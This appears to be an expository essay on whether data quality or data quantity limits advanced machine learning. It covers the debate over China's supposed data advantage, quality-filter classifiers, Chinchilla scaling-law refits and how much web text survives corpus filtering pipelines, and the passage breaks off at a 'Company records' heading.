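# Data quality versus data quantity as the bottleneck in advanced machine learning

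## The claim that the most data wins, and the first replies to it

In machine learning, a program learns to do a task from examples, called training data, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nearly everything now sold as artificial intelligence (AI) relies on machine learning. Developers can try to improve a program by collecting more data or by improving the data they already have, and people in the field disagree about whether the quantity or the quality of data does more to limit the most advanced systems.

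The disagreement reached a wide audience in 2017 as an argument about China. That December, Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist and former head of Google China, and Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group published a white paper, *AI in China*. They wrote that a strong researcher who has plenty of data will outdo a brilliant one who has little. Axios quoted the line in *New paper*, along with their view that it held for countries as well as companies. According to Quartz, they called dataset size "the most important source of competitive advantage in AI". They argued that clever people had to adjust the algorithm, but that applying it came down to data: "who has it first, and who has more."

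Lee and Triolo based their claim on the daily habits of Chinese consumers, who were on course to spend about $8 trillion through their phones in 2017, some 50 times the American figure. They also ordered about ten times as many meals by app as Americans and used shared bicycles 300 times as much. Each transaction leaves a record, and China had 800 million internet users to produce them. Lee and Triolo called this data advantage "insurmountable". They granted that China trailed the United States in engineering talent and in the hardware for robots and self-driving cars, which makes their claim bolder, because data would have to outweigh both.

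In September 2018, Lee told the China Development Forum that if data were petroleum, China would be Saudi Arabia, as Gao and Wu (2018) reported in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*. He repeated the comparison in New York two weeks later, and Asia Society used it as the title of *Data Is the New Oil. And China Is the New Saudi Arabia* (2018). When he presented his book *AI Superpowers* at New York University, he predicted that China could pass the United States in business uses of AI in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*.

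The comparison to oil assumes that data is interchangeable. One barrel of crude can usually replace another, so whoever has the most barrels has the most to sell. Lee's critics mostly denied that this is true of data, and their reasons depend on what happens to data once a developer uses it.

### How a model learns from data

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds in an example, and the model produces a prediction. The training program compares that prediction with the right answer and computes the loss, a measure of prediction error. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After millions or billions of these steps, each on new examples, the parameters reflect the regularities in the data. They also reflect its mistakes, because the program adjusts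 them toward a wrong answer just as much as toward a right one.

In labelled data, a person has attached the right answer to every example. A radiologist may have marked the tumour on a scan, or a worker may have drawn a box around each pedestrian in a street photograph. Someone usually has to pay for this work.

Training on ordinary text mostly avoids this cost, because a program can hide the next word and use it as the answer. Developers of language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. They measure the corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model has read all but the last word. If it gives "mat" a probability of 25 percent, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25,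 or about 1.39. At 50 percent the loss would fall to 0.69, and at complete certainty to zero. Researchers report the average loss over many tokens. Labelled examples and human ratings matter more in the smaller stages of training that follow.

Compute is the total arithmetic done in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A common rule of thumb is six FLOPs per parameter for each training token, so a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens uses about 120 billion billion FLOPs. Under this rule, every training token takes compute whether or not the model learns anything from it.

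### Which data, and for what?

Jeffrey Ding, who translated Chinese writing on AI for a weekly newsletter while a doctoral student at Oxford, objected to talk of "the most data" because data is always specific to an application. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he said that having the most mobile-phone users doesn't help a country build self-driving cars. Ding also thought the technology was making real-world data less decisive. He believed that Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had driven more miles in simulation than on roads over the previous year, and he pointed to methods that reached the same performance with less data.

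Ding was writing about the AI of his day, when a face recogniser and a translation system each needed its own dataset. His point applies less neatly to language models, because a single pretraining corpus, gathered from the web for no particular task, now supports translation, programming and many other uses. It still counts against the evidence Lee and Triolo offered, though, because pretraining corpora are not made up of records of noodle orders and bicycle rides.

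Ding had earlier scored both countries on four "drivers" of AI in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a March 2018 report from the Future of Humanity Institute. Each score is a percentage of the world total, and he averaged the measures when a driver had more than one.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one reprogrammable type of chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
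| Data | Mobile-phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | Number of AI companies; investment in them; start-up funding | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

China led only on data and finished with about half the American score. Ding then used the index to examine a view close to Lee's. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, held that data was the "primary means of production" and that China's lead in it would make up for its deficits elsewhere. If data has a weight of *w* and each other driver a weight of one, the two countries' scores are equal when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6, which puts *w* at about 5.2. Ding himself wrote that data would need more than four times the importance of each other driver.

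The data row is the weakest input to the calculation. Ding counted phones because he could find no figure for the American share of the world's data, and he conceded that the index left out data quality, which he had no way to quantify. He also weighted the drivers equally for lack of a better option, since AI experts in an earlier survey had not agreed on which input mattered most. Still, the exercise shows how heavily the claim of an "insurmountable" advantage depended on the weight given to data. Even with a measure of data that favored China, the lead in data had to count for several times as much as chips or researchers before it closed the gap.

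Raw counts could also mislead within a single application. Commentators often cited China's database of more than a billion facial images as a sign of its lead in face recognition. Few mentioned that the FBI had access to over 640 million, as Vanian (2019) noted in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, an article based on an interview with Ding. Ding also doubted counts of Chinese AI specialists, some of whom might hold only a technical certificate.

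### Sheehan's five dimensions

In MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), Matt Sheehan identified another flaw in counting phones by country: American technology companies draw most of their users, and so most of their data, from outside the United States. Sheehan was a fellow at MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago. He knew the opposing case, and he and Lee co-wrote an essay on China's rise in AI for a Hoover Institution collection. He compared data to labour, since an economy depends not only on how many workers it has but also on what they can do and whether they can move to where the work is. He therefore divided data into five dimensions: quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access.

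South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* rated China and the United States as tied on quantity of data, where everybody had assumed China led. The messaging app WeChat had grown very fast on Chinese users alone but levelled off at 1.1 billion, while Facebook had 2.3 billion users worldwide. Sheehan thought Chinese companies could grow faster at the start, but American ones could eventually grow larger.

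He put China ahead on depth, meaning how many aspects of a person's behaviour the data records. City dwellers in China ran much more of their offline lives through their phones, so companies such as Tencent or Meituan could follow a user from a bicycle trip to a restaurant to a doctor's appointment. American companies knew what people searched for and liked, but rather less about what they did next.

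China also led on access, above all to data from public spaces. City governments there had given companies such as Alibaba footage from traffic and security cameras, while some American cities were banning facial recognition. But Sheehan cautioned that many of the cameras had no AI equipment, and that the systems behind the others often could not store the footage properly or combine it with other data.

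The United States led on quality, which for Sheehan covered both accuracy and the way an organisation structures and stores its records. He illustrated accuracy with a model that the Chinese government might train to predict the worst smog days by finding links between past pollution and hundreds of other variables. If officials had recorded past pollution wrongly, the model would learn false links and give false warnings. Sheehan thought such errors were common in Chinese public and private datasets. His example for storage was a diagnostic model, which can be trained on a consistent digital database of symptoms and diagnoses but not on a few thousand handwritten slips with the same information. American hospitals and companies began digitising their records long before Chinese ones did.

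He again gave the United States the advantage on diversity, because Google and Facebook had users of many languages and ethnicities. A face recogniser trained on a billion Chinese faces would do very well in China but might struggle in Norway or Ethiopia. China's one offsetting strength was that its users ranged from the rich in Shanghai to poor farmers in Guizhou, which might help its companies in other emerging markets.

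Each side therefore leads on two dimensions, and the fifth is a tie. Sheehan described his ratings as relatively subjective and invited suggestions for measuring the dimensions properly, so the tally proves little, but separating the dimensions is more useful. Payments and meal deliveries, the core of Lee and Triolo's case, are evidence of depth, which is much more valuable to a company that recommends restaurants than to one that builds translation software.

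Sheehan also thought this kind of data might come to matter less. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had mastered the board game Go using data it generated by playing against itself. He wrote that if such methods spread, advanced chips and research talent would become more valuable relative to data.

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, whom the South China Morning Post interviewed about Sheehan's findings, called the Chinese data advantage a myth that helped opponents of American privacy law. If the country with the most data wins, any American rule that limits data collection seems to help China.

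### Data ready for an experiment

Lee's critics had so far shown that data was harder to count than it seemed. In 2020, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a different measure. *Messier than Oil*, their paper on military AI, dismisses comparisons of raw data totals as oversimplified and argues that what matters is which country first reaches the "experimentation phase" for a given application. Reaching that phase requires storing the relevant data digitally, cleaning and transforming it, labelling it, and preparing it for training an algorithm. The first country to get there can start building and testing while its rivals are still preparing their data.

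By this standard, a country with an enormous archive and nobody to label it ranks behind one with a modest dataset ready to use. Countries also have to be ranked separately for each application, as Ding's objection would require. *The Geopolitics of Data*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the CSET paper, gives the example of a self-driving tank on ground full of shell craters, for which traffic data from civilian cars would be useless. CSET's researchers concluded that no country had a clear overall advantage in military AI.

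Their doubts about commercial data do not apply to commerce. Lee and Triolo were writing largely about what they called "Internet AI", businesses that depend on their own customers' records, and for a food-delivery company those records are the relevant data. The criterion of readiness still applies, because a delivery company also has to clean and organise its records before it can train on them.

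War on the Rocks reported that Jack Shanahan, the general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the oil comparison misdescribed most data and preferred to compare it to mineral ore. The two comparisons differ less than they seem to, since crude oil also needs refining, but the ore comparison places more emphasis on that step.

Evidence of the same trouble had already come from China, where the research firm IDC and the technology outlet Qbitai surveyed 143 people in the AI industry in 2019. South China Morning Post's *Lack of quality data, tech talent hinder wider AI adoption in China* reported that more than 60 percent called it "very difficult" to put AI systems into use under current conditions. It named poor data and a shortage of skilled people as the main obstacles. People Matters' *AI talent in massive demand in China* (2019) reported a weaker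 finding, using the same figure for those who found it "difficult or extremely difficult". It added that 51.7 percent named the lack of qualified staff as their greatest challenge. A longer version of the Post's story on LINE Today reported that many organisations had no dedicated team to label and clean data.

This small opinion survey covered companies that were adopting AI, not building the most advanced models. Respondents also complained of high costs and uncertainty about what to use AI for, and 73 percent of companies had put several AI applications into use despite the difficulty. The survey still carries some weight because its respondents worked in the supposed Saudi Arabia of data, and half of them said their greatest shortage was staff.

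The Chinese government has since made data a national strategic resource and set up a National Data Bureau to oversee it, according to the University of Virginia's *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026) reports that the programme still faces difficulties, including low-quality data and the reluctance of private firms to take part.

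### The argument in four premises

Ding, Sheehan and the CSET researchers were answering a question about countries. Their replies also suggest a general argument about anyone who builds AI, a company as much as a state. It has four premises:

1. Much of the data that people collect is unfit for use.
2. Making it fit takes labour and skill, and both are scarce.
3. Better data improves a model more than additional raw data does.
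4. Quality and talent, and not volume, therefore separate one competitor from another.

The fourth is strictly a conclusion, but it counts as a premise here because its claim about competition needs its own evidence. The following sections define "quality" and "bottleneck", then test each of the four premises.

Sheehan's handwritten diagnoses show that some data is useless, but not how much. That share has to be measured, and it may depend on the use, since a record that is worthless for one model could be good for another.

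The claim about labour and skill depends on their being scarce. Nobody disputes that preparing data is laborious. By one estimate in War on the Rocks, a typical defence analyst spends as much as 80 percent of the working day finding, accessing and cleaning data. But if any company can buy or automate this work, it gives no company an edge over the others.

Testing the claim that better data helps more than additional raw data requires experiments that hold something constant. Compute is the natural choice, because training on each token takes computation. Researchers can train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one on carefully chosen text and one on raw text, and compare their losses or test scores. A developer with more compute must also choose between repeating the chosen text and adding some of the text it had left out.

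The claim about competitors could fail even if the other three hold. If every serious developer can hire people with the same skills or copy the same cleaning methods, better data will improve all their models without giving any developer an advantage. And if one developer has a large amount of good data that its rivals cannot obtain, volume may decide who leads, much as Lee and Triolo said.

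## What quality, quantity and bottleneck mean

Anyone who claims that better data beats more data needs a way to tell which data is better. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) lists the properties that information systems researchers usually check in business records: accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness, uniqueness and validity. Most of these also apply to training data, where diversity and fit to the task matter at least as much.

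| Property | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Statements and labels are true | A worker labels a pedestrian as a lamp post |
| Completeness | No necessary part is missing | A patient record lacks the diagnosis |
| Consistency | The same thing always has the same form | Dates put the day first in one file and the month first in the next |
| Freedom from duplicates | Each item appears once | Three hundred websites carry the same agency story |
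| Diversity | The items cover the range of cases the model will meet | A face dataset contains one ethnic group |
| Fit to the task | The data resembles what the model will work on | A translation company trains on restaurant orders |

A checker can judge accuracy one item at a time, but finding duplicates and gaps in diversity requires looking at the whole collection, and judging fit requires knowing what the model is for. The properties can also conflict. For example, deleting every oddly written page makes a corpus more consistent but less diverse.

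### Three hard cases

Data quality depends on what the data is for, so no one can judge it by inspecting the data alone. Civilian traffic data that is accurate, complete, consistent and free of duplicates would be excellent for a self-driving taxi but useless for a self-driving tank.

Suppose a well-written travel page gives Lyon as the capital of France. How much this error matters depends on the measure. A language model learns from every token, and if the page has 600, the other 599 may be useful prose. Deleting the page would hardly change the model's average loss. A user who asks for the capital cares only about the one wrong token, but a model trained on thousands of other pages that give Paris as the capital will probably still answer correctly.

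A filter may well let the page through. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had used for its language model GPT-3. The filter is a classifier that separates text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from ordinary web pages. They ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores.

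The scores did vary with topic and style. Among opinion pieces in American high-school newspapers, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than articles about food. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than Pulitzer-winning non-fiction. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that there is no universal standard of high-quality text, because the right text depends on the use.

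Some newer filters take truth into account. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, includes factual reliability among its criteria for labelling documents, and the scoring instructions in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) put misinformation in the lowest class. In both projects, a large model labelled a sample, and the developers then trained a smaller classifier to reproduce the labels across the corpus. *Gaperon* reports that its classifier has an F1 score of about 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong picks and missed ones. To reject the Lyon page, such a classifier would have to learn a fact about France as well as what an unreliable website looks like.

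A German essay in an English corpus may be accurate, original and well written, but training an English-only model on it mostly wastes compute. A developer who wants a multilingual model might value the essay above one more English page.

Classifiers trained on English do not resolve this, because they disagree with one another. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, scored pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive used to make most open text corpora. Under the classifier from DCLM, an open project on building training sets, the median non-English website scored 0.29 and the median English one 0.0005. Under a classifier from Nvidia's Nemotron project, English sites scored higher, with a median of 0.49 against 0.37 for non-English sites. The non-English figures pool all languages other than English, so German alone might score differently. Ostendorff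 uses "quality" to mean only a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, and warns that this prediction is itself a proxy for a model's test scores.

Training a classifier in the language of the pages it will classify improves it considerably. *FineWeb-Edu*, a widely used English corpus, includes a classifier for educational pages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compared this classifier with one trained on Portuguese, using GPT-4o's scores as the standard. On Portuguese pages, the English classifier had an F1 of 0.48 and the Portuguese one 0.77.

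### What a quality score measures

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) examines how filtering by classifier works. A developer starts with a small reference set of trusted text, such as clear answers to questions, and a huge pool of raw data that has not been filtered for quality. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. The developer then trains a classifier on equal numbers of documents from each collection to tell which collection a document came from. The classifier gives each document in the pool a score between 0 and 1, which is the estimated chance that it belongs to the reference set. The developer keeps the documents with the highest scores, say the top 10 percent.

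An ideal classifier gives a document the score p/(p + q), where p is how likely the document is in the reference set and q is how likely it is in the pool. The ranking therefore depends on how likely a document is in the reference set relative to the pool, not just on how closely it resembles the reference set. Suppose one document has p = 6 and q = 6 in some common unit, and another has p = 2 and q = 0.5. The first is three times as typical of the reference set, but it scores 0.5 while the second scores 0.8, because documents like the second are rare in the pool.

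The same thing happened in training. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on stricter and stricter selections from RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, using several reference sets in turn. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. But with most reference sets, the models' loss on the reference text, a measure of how badly they predicted it, fell at first and then rose. With two of the sets, some of the strictest selections gave a higher loss than no filtering. When the researchers split one reference set into ten parts by score, the loss kept falling on the part least like ordinary web text and rose sharply on the part most like it.

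They also tried importance sampling, which does aim to copy the mix of the reference set. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of model-written answers, importance sampling led to better predictions of the reference text, but the classifier led to better test scores.

People often justify filtering by saying that good text is too scarce to train on alone. To test this, Nait Saada and colleagues used the best-scoring 20 percent of the pool as a new reference set, which was large enough to train on without repetition. They trained a second classifier with it and kept the top 1 percent by the new scores. A model trained on that 1 percent reached 53.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50.1 percent for a model trained on the new reference set.

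They conclude that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad data at scale, and less by imitating good data. The scoring rule supports this, since a document ranks higher partly for being unlike most of the web. The 53.8 percent result is weaker support than it seems, because its reference set was already filtered web text, not hand-picked writing, and the winning model trained on a very small fraction of the pool, which is fairly close to selecting only the best data.

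Quality scores also reflect incidental features of the reference set. OpenOrca's documents were shorter than those in the pool, and the classifier trained on them gave short documents higher scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. The average *FineWeb-Edu* score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. Across the three classifiers they tested, between 5 and a little over 7 percent of pages passed a common threshold only after being rewritten. They treat this as a flaw, and it may be one, but a clearer layout could also make the same facts easier to learn. They did not train models on the two versions to find out.

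It is safest to define data quality by results. One dataset is better than another for a stated purpose if the same model does better at that purpose when trained on the same number of tokens from the first dataset instead of the second. A classifier's quality score is a prediction of that result.

### Counting data

The quantity of data depends on the unit used to measure it. In 2022 DeepMind trained a language model called Chinchilla on a collection that included 1.1 billion news articles and 4 million books. The news had 275 times as many documents as the books but took up only about 1.3 times as much disk space. DeepMind nonetheless drew three times as much of Chinchilla's training text from the books as from the news (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*).

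Tokens are a better unit, but a developer can count them in the unfiltered pool, after filtering, or as the model processes them in training. The training count includes repeats. Chinchilla's was 1.4 trillion tokens, which included 3.4 epochs, or full passes, over Wikipedia and about a fifth of a pass over the news. A company that advertises the size of its archive is usually giving the unfiltered count. The formulas that predict loss use the training count, and the basic ones assume that little of the data repeats.

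### Finding the bottleneck

The bottleneck is the input whose improvement would yield the largest gain for a given cost. A scarce or badly flawed input is not the bottleneck if improving something else would yield the same gain at a lower cost.

Hoffmann and colleagues provided a way to put numbers on this. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

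L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The first term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the second is the extra loss from limited training data.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At those values the model term is about 0.08, the data term about 0.16 and the total loss about 1.94. The constant makes up 87 percent of the total, but it can't be the bottleneck, because neither more data nor a larger model would reduce it.

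Since compute grows in proportion to both inputs, doubling either one costs the same, and only the gains differ:

- Doubling the data multiplies its term by 0.82 and lowers the loss by about 0.029.
- Doubling the model multiplies its term by 0.79 and lowers the loss by about 0.0175.

Data is the bottleneck on these numbers, with a gain about 1.6 times as large.

The constants are only illustrative, however, and later work has changed them enough to overturn the result. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again, leaving out five outliers. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and that rounding the published exponents had made the fit worse. Their version is:

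L = 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658 + 1.8172

Doubling either Chinchilla's data or its model size now lowers the loss by about 0.017. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) obtained very similar constants from the same data, but found that more flexible statistical methods fit that data better than the formula did.

The broader finding of 2022, that model and data should grow at about the same rate, has held up better than the constants. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the points again and confirmed this finding, but with an uncertainty more than forty times as wide as Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. Long-range forecasts are less reliable. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took curves fitted to four published sets of training runs and extended them to 300 times the compute of the largest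 run. Curves that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fit gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

Doubling the data and doubling the model give nearly equal gains at Chinchilla's size because Hoffmann and colleagues chose that size to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute. If doubling the data had clearly beaten doubling the model, a smaller model with more data would have been the better choice. A developer who can move compute freely between model size and data will keep doing so until neither is the bottleneck. Data becomes the bottleneck when something stops the developer from trading model size for more data, such as a shortage of usable text.

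The answer also depends on which costs a developer counts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. With the corrected constants, doubling that model's size would lower its loss about five times as much as doubling its data, although this extrapolates the formula far beyond the training runs used to fit it. If only training compute counts, model size was the bottleneck. But developers often train small models for this long on purpose, because they cost less to run. None of these calculations includes the price of collecting, licensing or cleaning the data.

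### Putting quality into the formula

Chinchilla's formula treats every token as equally good. Subramanyam and colleagues added a quality score Q, which is 1 for clean data and approaches 0 as the data gets worse:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

A, B, E and the three exponents are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. With Q = 1 the formula has the same form as Chinchilla's. (Their reprint of Chinchilla's own formula has minus signs in the exponents, a misprint under which more data would raise the loss.)

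Effective data is the amount of clean data that would teach a model as much as a given amount of imperfect data. Setting the formula's data terms for imperfect and clean data equal gives D^β Q^γ = (effective data)^β, so effective data is D × Q^(γ/β).

To estimate the exponents, Subramanyam and colleagues trained small models on two tasks, English-to-German translation and ordinary language modelling. For each task, they combined three dataset sizes with seven levels of quality and ran each combination three times, for a total of 63 runs. The translation datasets ranged from 500,000 to 2 million sentence pairs, and the language-modelling datasets from 100 million to 10 billion tokens.

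They lowered quality by damaging up to half of the samples. In each damaged sample, they replaced half the tokens, using blank filler for translation and random other tokens for language modelling. Q is the share of samples left undamaged, so at Q = 0.5 about a quarter of all tokens were replaced. The figures below come from their Huber fits, which limit the influence of outlying runs.

| Task | β | γ | γ/β | Share of the data's value left at Q = 0.5 |
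|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | about 50% |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | about 62% |

In language modelling, a corpus with half its samples damaged was worth about as much as its clean half alone, even though half the tokens in the damaged samples were intact. In translation, the damaged samples kept roughly a quarter of their value.

This matters when deciding what to do with bad data. Deleting the damaged half of the language-modelling corpus would leave the loss about the same and halve the training compute. In translation, deletion would raise the loss, since about 147 million tokens with half the samples damaged gave a loss of 1.47, while 73 million clean tokens gave 1.57. Repairing the damaged samples would help in both tasks, but would have its own cost.

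Subramanyam and colleagues describe the decline in effective data as "sublinear" in both tasks, meaning that data loses value more slowly than its quality falls, but their results clearly support this only for translation. They base the description on γ being below 1. However, γ is the exponent on quality in the loss term, and by their own definition of effective data the number to compare with 1 is γ/β, a conversion their appendix also makes. This ratio is 0.69 in translation and 1.01 in language modelling, where value therefore falls roughly in proportion to quality. A separate fit to the language models' losses on what they call unseen data gives 0.86, or about 55 percent of the value at Q = 0.5, so the decline may be slightly sublinear there too.

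The experiments cover less than the formula suggests. Each task used a single model size, so the runs could not test whether quality matters more or less to a larger model. Random damage is also an unusually simple fault. Random errors in different documents follow no pattern, so they mostly dilute what a model learns, but if a hundred travel sites copy the mistake about Lyon, a model can learn it as a pattern. Random damage also differs from faults such as advertisements, which are usually grammatical, and duplicates, which may contain no wrong tokens.

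In real web data, the share of damaged documents is unknown, so no one can measure Q directly. Subramanyam and colleagues suggest choosing several measurable faults, weighting each one and combining them into a score, which leaves the definition of quality to whoever sets the weights.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether training on one dataset gives a lower loss on a second dataset's text than training on the second dataset itself, which would be a strong sign that the first is better. They first compared datasets in which they had shuffled the words in different shares of the documents. Datasets with less shuffling mostly passed the test against those with more. They then sorted real web pages into groups by classifier score and found no consistent order. Groups with middling scores did better than both the bottom 30 percent and the top 5 percent.

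## How much collected data cannot be used

Web text is the best place to test whether much collected data is unfit for use, because several open projects have published how much each of their filters removes. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) started from one of the largest pools, 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens of text extracted from everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2023. The finished training set has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the pool.

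Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) write in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that the same pipeline keeps about 1 percent, but this is a loose rounding, since they give the same figure of 3.8 trillion tokens. When they ran the pipeline on a random sample of 670 million tokens, 2.1 percent survived. This percentage is probably higher than for the full pool because the sample has fewer duplicates. The sample is about one part in 360,000 of the pool, so if a page has nine copies in the pool, the sample will almost never contain two of them, and the pipeline has no duplicate to remove.

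The 1.6 percent figure includes many near-copies that remain in DCLM's finished set. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) estimates that only about 1 trillion of the set's tokens are distinct, or about 0.4 percent of the pool.

### What the filters remove

Mohri and colleagues also ran three of DCLM's filters separately on their sample. The English filter left 28.2 percent of the tokens. The repetition filter, which rejects pages with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases, left 45.3 percent. The stop-word filter, which requires at least two uses of common English words such as "the" and "and", left 50.4 percent. All the rule-based cleaning together left 13 percent, and removing duplicates and low-scoring pages reduced this to 2.1 percent.

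The three figures overlap because many pages fail more than one filter. A page in Turkish, for example, fails the English filter and usually the stop-word filter too. If the three filters worked independently, they would together leave 6.4 percent, less than half of what remains after these filters and several more. Of every 100 tokens in the sample, about 72 fail the English filter, 15 pass it but fail another rule, 11 pass the rules but are in duplicates or low-scoring pages, and 2 remain.

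*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a newer crawl, from 2025. The project filtered 10,000 files containing 425 billion tokens. Its language filter removed 81 percent of the tokens, and its quality rules removed about 8 percent. It kept 8.8 percent, before removing duplicates. The published counts do not account for the other 2 percent or so. In both projects, roughly half of the English text passed the quality rules.

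The results depend heavily on whether data is counted in tokens or documents. Gowtham and colleagues counted tokens with the GPT-2 tokenizer, which splits most other languages into more pieces than English. By number of documents, only about two thirds of the material was non-English. Their rule against very short pages removed 9 million documents but only 0.1 percent of the tokens.

Much of the text that passes the filters is duplicated. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes collecting 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. An English filter and other rules reduced these to 38.8 billion. Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies, and removing these and near-copies left 9.7 billion.

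Copies took up even more of Portugal's national web archive, which saves some news sites every day. *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) processed 5.4 billion entries from the archive to build a corpus of European Portuguese. Its rules let through 731 million documents, of which 80 percent were copies. A quality classifier and a second search for duplicates then reduced the corpus to 24.6 million documents.

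The table shows how much of the raw material was left after each stage.

| Source | Raw material | Unit | Language filter and rules | Removal of duplicates | Final selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and colleagues | Sample of DCLM's pool | Tokens | 13% | not given | 2.1% |
| Gowtham and colleagues | Part of one 2025 crawl | Tokens | 8.8% | not given | not given |
| *Olmo 3* | 104 crawls | Documents | 15.4% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
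| Vinagre and colleagues | Portuguese web archive | Documents | 13.6% | 2.7% | 0.5% |

The share of data that developers keep also depends on how they collected it. The Olmo 3 developers also collected 238 million academic PDFs and kept 108 million, or 45 percent. They had pointed their crawler at academic sites and paper repositories, so much of the selection happened before collection. Only 2.3 percent of the PDFs that yielded usable text were near-copies. The developers removed another 4.9 percent because they contained personal information that nobody had meant to publish. A document such as a bank statement should be left out even if it is accurate, for reasons unrelated to quality.

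### Pipelines that keep more

A retention rate depends on the pipeline as well as on the web text it processes, and two groups have kept a good deal more text by making different choices. Su and colleagues, at Nvidia, thought that DCLM discarded too much for developers who want to train on 15 trillion tokens. They used 99 crawls to build a dataset with 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of original text, about four times as many as DCLM has.

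Nemotron-CC scored each document with three classifiers instead of one and used the highest score, so a page that only one classifier favoured could still rank well. It also changed the program that extracts text from web pages and stopped applying the usual filtering rules to high-scoring pages. In a test on 13 crawls, these last two changes raised the amount of high-scoring text from 80 billion to 127 billion tokens. The rules alone had been removing 18 percent of the high-scoring text.

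The additional text did little visible harm. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, mostly from the dataset under test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the model trained with their full set scored 53.0 percent and the one trained with DCLM scored 53.4 percent. However, their set contains 1.9 trillion tokens that a language model wrote from the original pages, and these may have made up for weaker originals.

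FLUX saves text by deleting bad lines instead of whole documents. If an article contains a cookie notice and an invitation to "follow us", the program cuts those two lines and keeps the rest, unless the cuts remove more than 5 percent of the words. Gowtham and colleagues kept 50 billion tokens from a single crawl this way, compared with 40 billion for DCLM's pipeline. Vinagre and colleagues deleted very short and repeated lines before applying their rules, and 19 percent more documents passed in a test on one part of the archive. Many pages had failed only because of their menus and footers.

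Even the size of the raw pool depends on the software used to extract the text. Gowtham and colleagues ran several extractors on the same 10,000 files. Trafilatura extracted 137 billion tokens, and the one they chose extracted 280 billion. A pipeline that starts with Trafilatura tends to report a higher retention rate, because much of the text that Trafilatura misses is never counted in the raw pool. Comparing the retention rates of two pipelines can therefore be misleading unless both used the same extractor.

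### Company records

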